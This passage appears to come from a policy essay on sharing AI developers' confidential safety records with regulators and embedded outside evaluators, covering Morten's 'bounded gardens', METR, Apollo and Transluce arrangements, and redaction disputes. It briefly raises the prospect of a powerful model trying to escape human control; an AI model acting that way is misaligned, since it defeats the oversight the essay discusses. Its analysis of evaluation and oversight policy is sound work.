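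EMA's limited capacity was a bigger obstacle to publication than the courts. The agency suspended most publication in late 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam, made an exception for Covid-19 products, and resumed in stages from September 2023.

Anyone who registers with EMA can read the reports on screen, but people who want to download them must identify themselves and agree to use them only for non-commercial research. Nobody may use the reports to get a medicine approved.

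### Morten's bounded gardens

The law professor Christopher Morten (2023) proposes in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* that American regulators go further and create "bounded gardens" of company data, which non-commercial users could access on conditions that keep competitors out. He argues that trade secret law exists to stop rivals from exploiting a secret, and that the researchers, journalists and campaigners who want safety data rarely plan to compete. A regulator could therefore give them access while preserving most of the secret's commercial value.

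An agency that shares data on its own initiative can choose who sees it and on what terms. FOIA does not allow this, because an agency that releases a record under FOIA must release it to anyone who asks. FOIA can also be very slow. When people requested data on Pfizer's Covid vaccine in 2021, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked a court for 55 years to finish releasing it.

Morten's main illustration is hypothetical. The federal road safety agency already collects and publishes crash data from self-driving cars. He imagines that it also collects data from everyday driving, which researchers could use to check carmakers' claims but competitors could use to reconstruct the software. The agency would:

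- admit established safety researchers and other credible non-commercial users;
- keep out competitors and frivolous users;
- let visitors search the data and download some of them;
- forbid visitors to use the data commercially or pass them on.

His historical examples mostly support releasing evidence to the whole public, which is bolder than a bounded garden. In 1941 the FDA discovered deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by Winthrop Chemical. It told the press how the company's manufacturing had gone wrong, including that machines for two different drugs stood side by side. In 2016 Medicare's regulator publicly released an inspection report on the blood-testing company Theranos, eventually including passages about its secret device. Independent experts read it and judged the device unreliable. A bounded garden might have let the experts reach the same conclusion, but patients could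 not have read the report themselves.

Morten thinks many federal agencies already have the legal power to share trade secrets, though Congress has denied it to some, including the Federal Trade Commission. His interviewer in Written Description's *Morten Follow-Up* (2022) was less sure. One of Morten's examples is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It may disclose trade secrets to the public to protect health and safety, but only in a way "designed to preserve" their confidentiality, which the board interprets as releasing as little as possible. The same statute bars it from disclosing some voluntarily supplied safety information if that would discourage companies from supplying more. CAISI, the federal AI testing unit, depends on voluntary participation and could face the same difficulty. An AI law should therefore specify what an agency may share and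 with whom.

### Would the conditions hold for AI?

The limits on copying would work fairly well. Researchers could search transcripts on the agency's computers, which would keep test questions out of training data and be more practical than redacting hundreds of millions of transcripts for publication.

The ban on commercial use would be much harder to enforce. A researcher who learns why a training method works can use the idea in a later job at another developer, possibly without anyone noticing. The researchers best able to understand the records are also the ones developers most want to hire. The agency could make researchers wait before joining a competitor, but a long wait would deter many from seeking access.

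Morten's conditions are also designed to stop competitors, while AI data can attract attackers. A university researcher with no commercial motive could still have a dangerous method stolen. The evaluator METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename. In August 2026 METR nevertheless reported two near misses. In March attackers stole a key to public models, and in May others tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. If 50 university groups held copies of a developer's records, each would need comparable security, so the agency would do better to keep the records on its own machines.

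But American agencies have very little AI data to share. Morten assumes that a regulator can demand information, either before it approves a product or during an investigation. Under the state AI laws, developers keep the full records, and two developers have started giving outsiders access themselves.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar pledge.

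Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started work. Anthropic said it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. METR would see that information and publish its conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

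A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will assess how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards and tests work. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. The terms vary:

| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Its risk assessments | Non-public information |
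| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, on agreed subjects | Two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | A report on released models | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
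| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Some findings as work proceeds | Confidential information |

OpenAI can also ask the evaluators to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out further conditions. Transluce's staff need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research similarly insists on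 the right to explain the limits of its work.

The restriction on what Apollo can publish from conversations with OpenAI employees, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), could matter a good deal. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

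Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### A speedup of 1.97

METR's first results from inside Anthropic show what an evaluator can find and how little of it may reach the public. In August, Anthropic published a report saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below two, considered it more likely too high than too low, and then said that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup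 of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, something readers could not have worked out from the public report.

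Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the evidence it had to leave out, but it found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

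Earlier reviews had gone more smoothly. METR (2025) compared a public Anthropic report with the original and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. For a later report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the redactions on four criteria, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. The November assessment dealt with how quickly Anthropic is improving its models, which competitors would like to know.

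### Public disclosure or restricted access

Embedded evaluators can find errors that readers of a published test would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. Evaluators can also get mistakes corrected. In May, METR (2026) found that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

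However, six people can miss things, and outsiders cannot repeat an analysis without seeing the evidence. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is especially serious because the science is young. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, unlike accountants, who can check a company's books against settled rules. Cotra argues that nobody can develop such standards by relying on evaluators' private judgement. Public evidence would let researchers who disagree with METR show where it went wrong.

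Restricted access protects secrets better than publication does, which also reduces the legal risk. Morten notes that a company can share a trade secret under a duty of confidentiality without losing it, so a takings claim over restricted access should be weaker than one over publication. He is also more optimistic about the *Monsanto* decision than the later cases may justify. He reads *Horne* as requiring little more than that the product pose a real risk to the public.

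A developer required by law to host embedded evaluators in its offices could compare them to the union organisers in *Cedar Point*. The exception for inspections tied to permits would not help the government, because AI developers do not need a permit. Giving evaluators access to records over a secure connection would avoid the physical intrusion, but it would not resolve every objection to sharing secrets.

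The present arrangements avoid these disputes because the companies agreed to them, but this dependence on consent is also their main weakness. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Money may become another problem. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluators, what they should see or how they should report it.

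Relying on a regulator's goodwill has risks too. Morten describes how the Department of Agriculture removed decades of animal welfare inspection reports from its website in 2017, reportedly under pressure from businesses, and restored them in 2020 after lawsuits and action by Congress. FIFRA's rule is more secure because it gives the public a right to the studies. From 2028, Illinois will require audits that large AI developers cannot cancel, although the developers will still redact the published reports.

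A legislature could restrict access to the records hardest to publish and keep a public right to the rest. Accredited evaluators would see full transcripts, safeguard designs and training records, and an official would rule on redactions to their reports. The public would get results, test conditions and incident facts directly. Under that division, Anthropic could have kept the evidence about its research methods confidential, but it would have had to publish its estimate that the speedup was just below two and its doubts about whether the true figure was above or below two.
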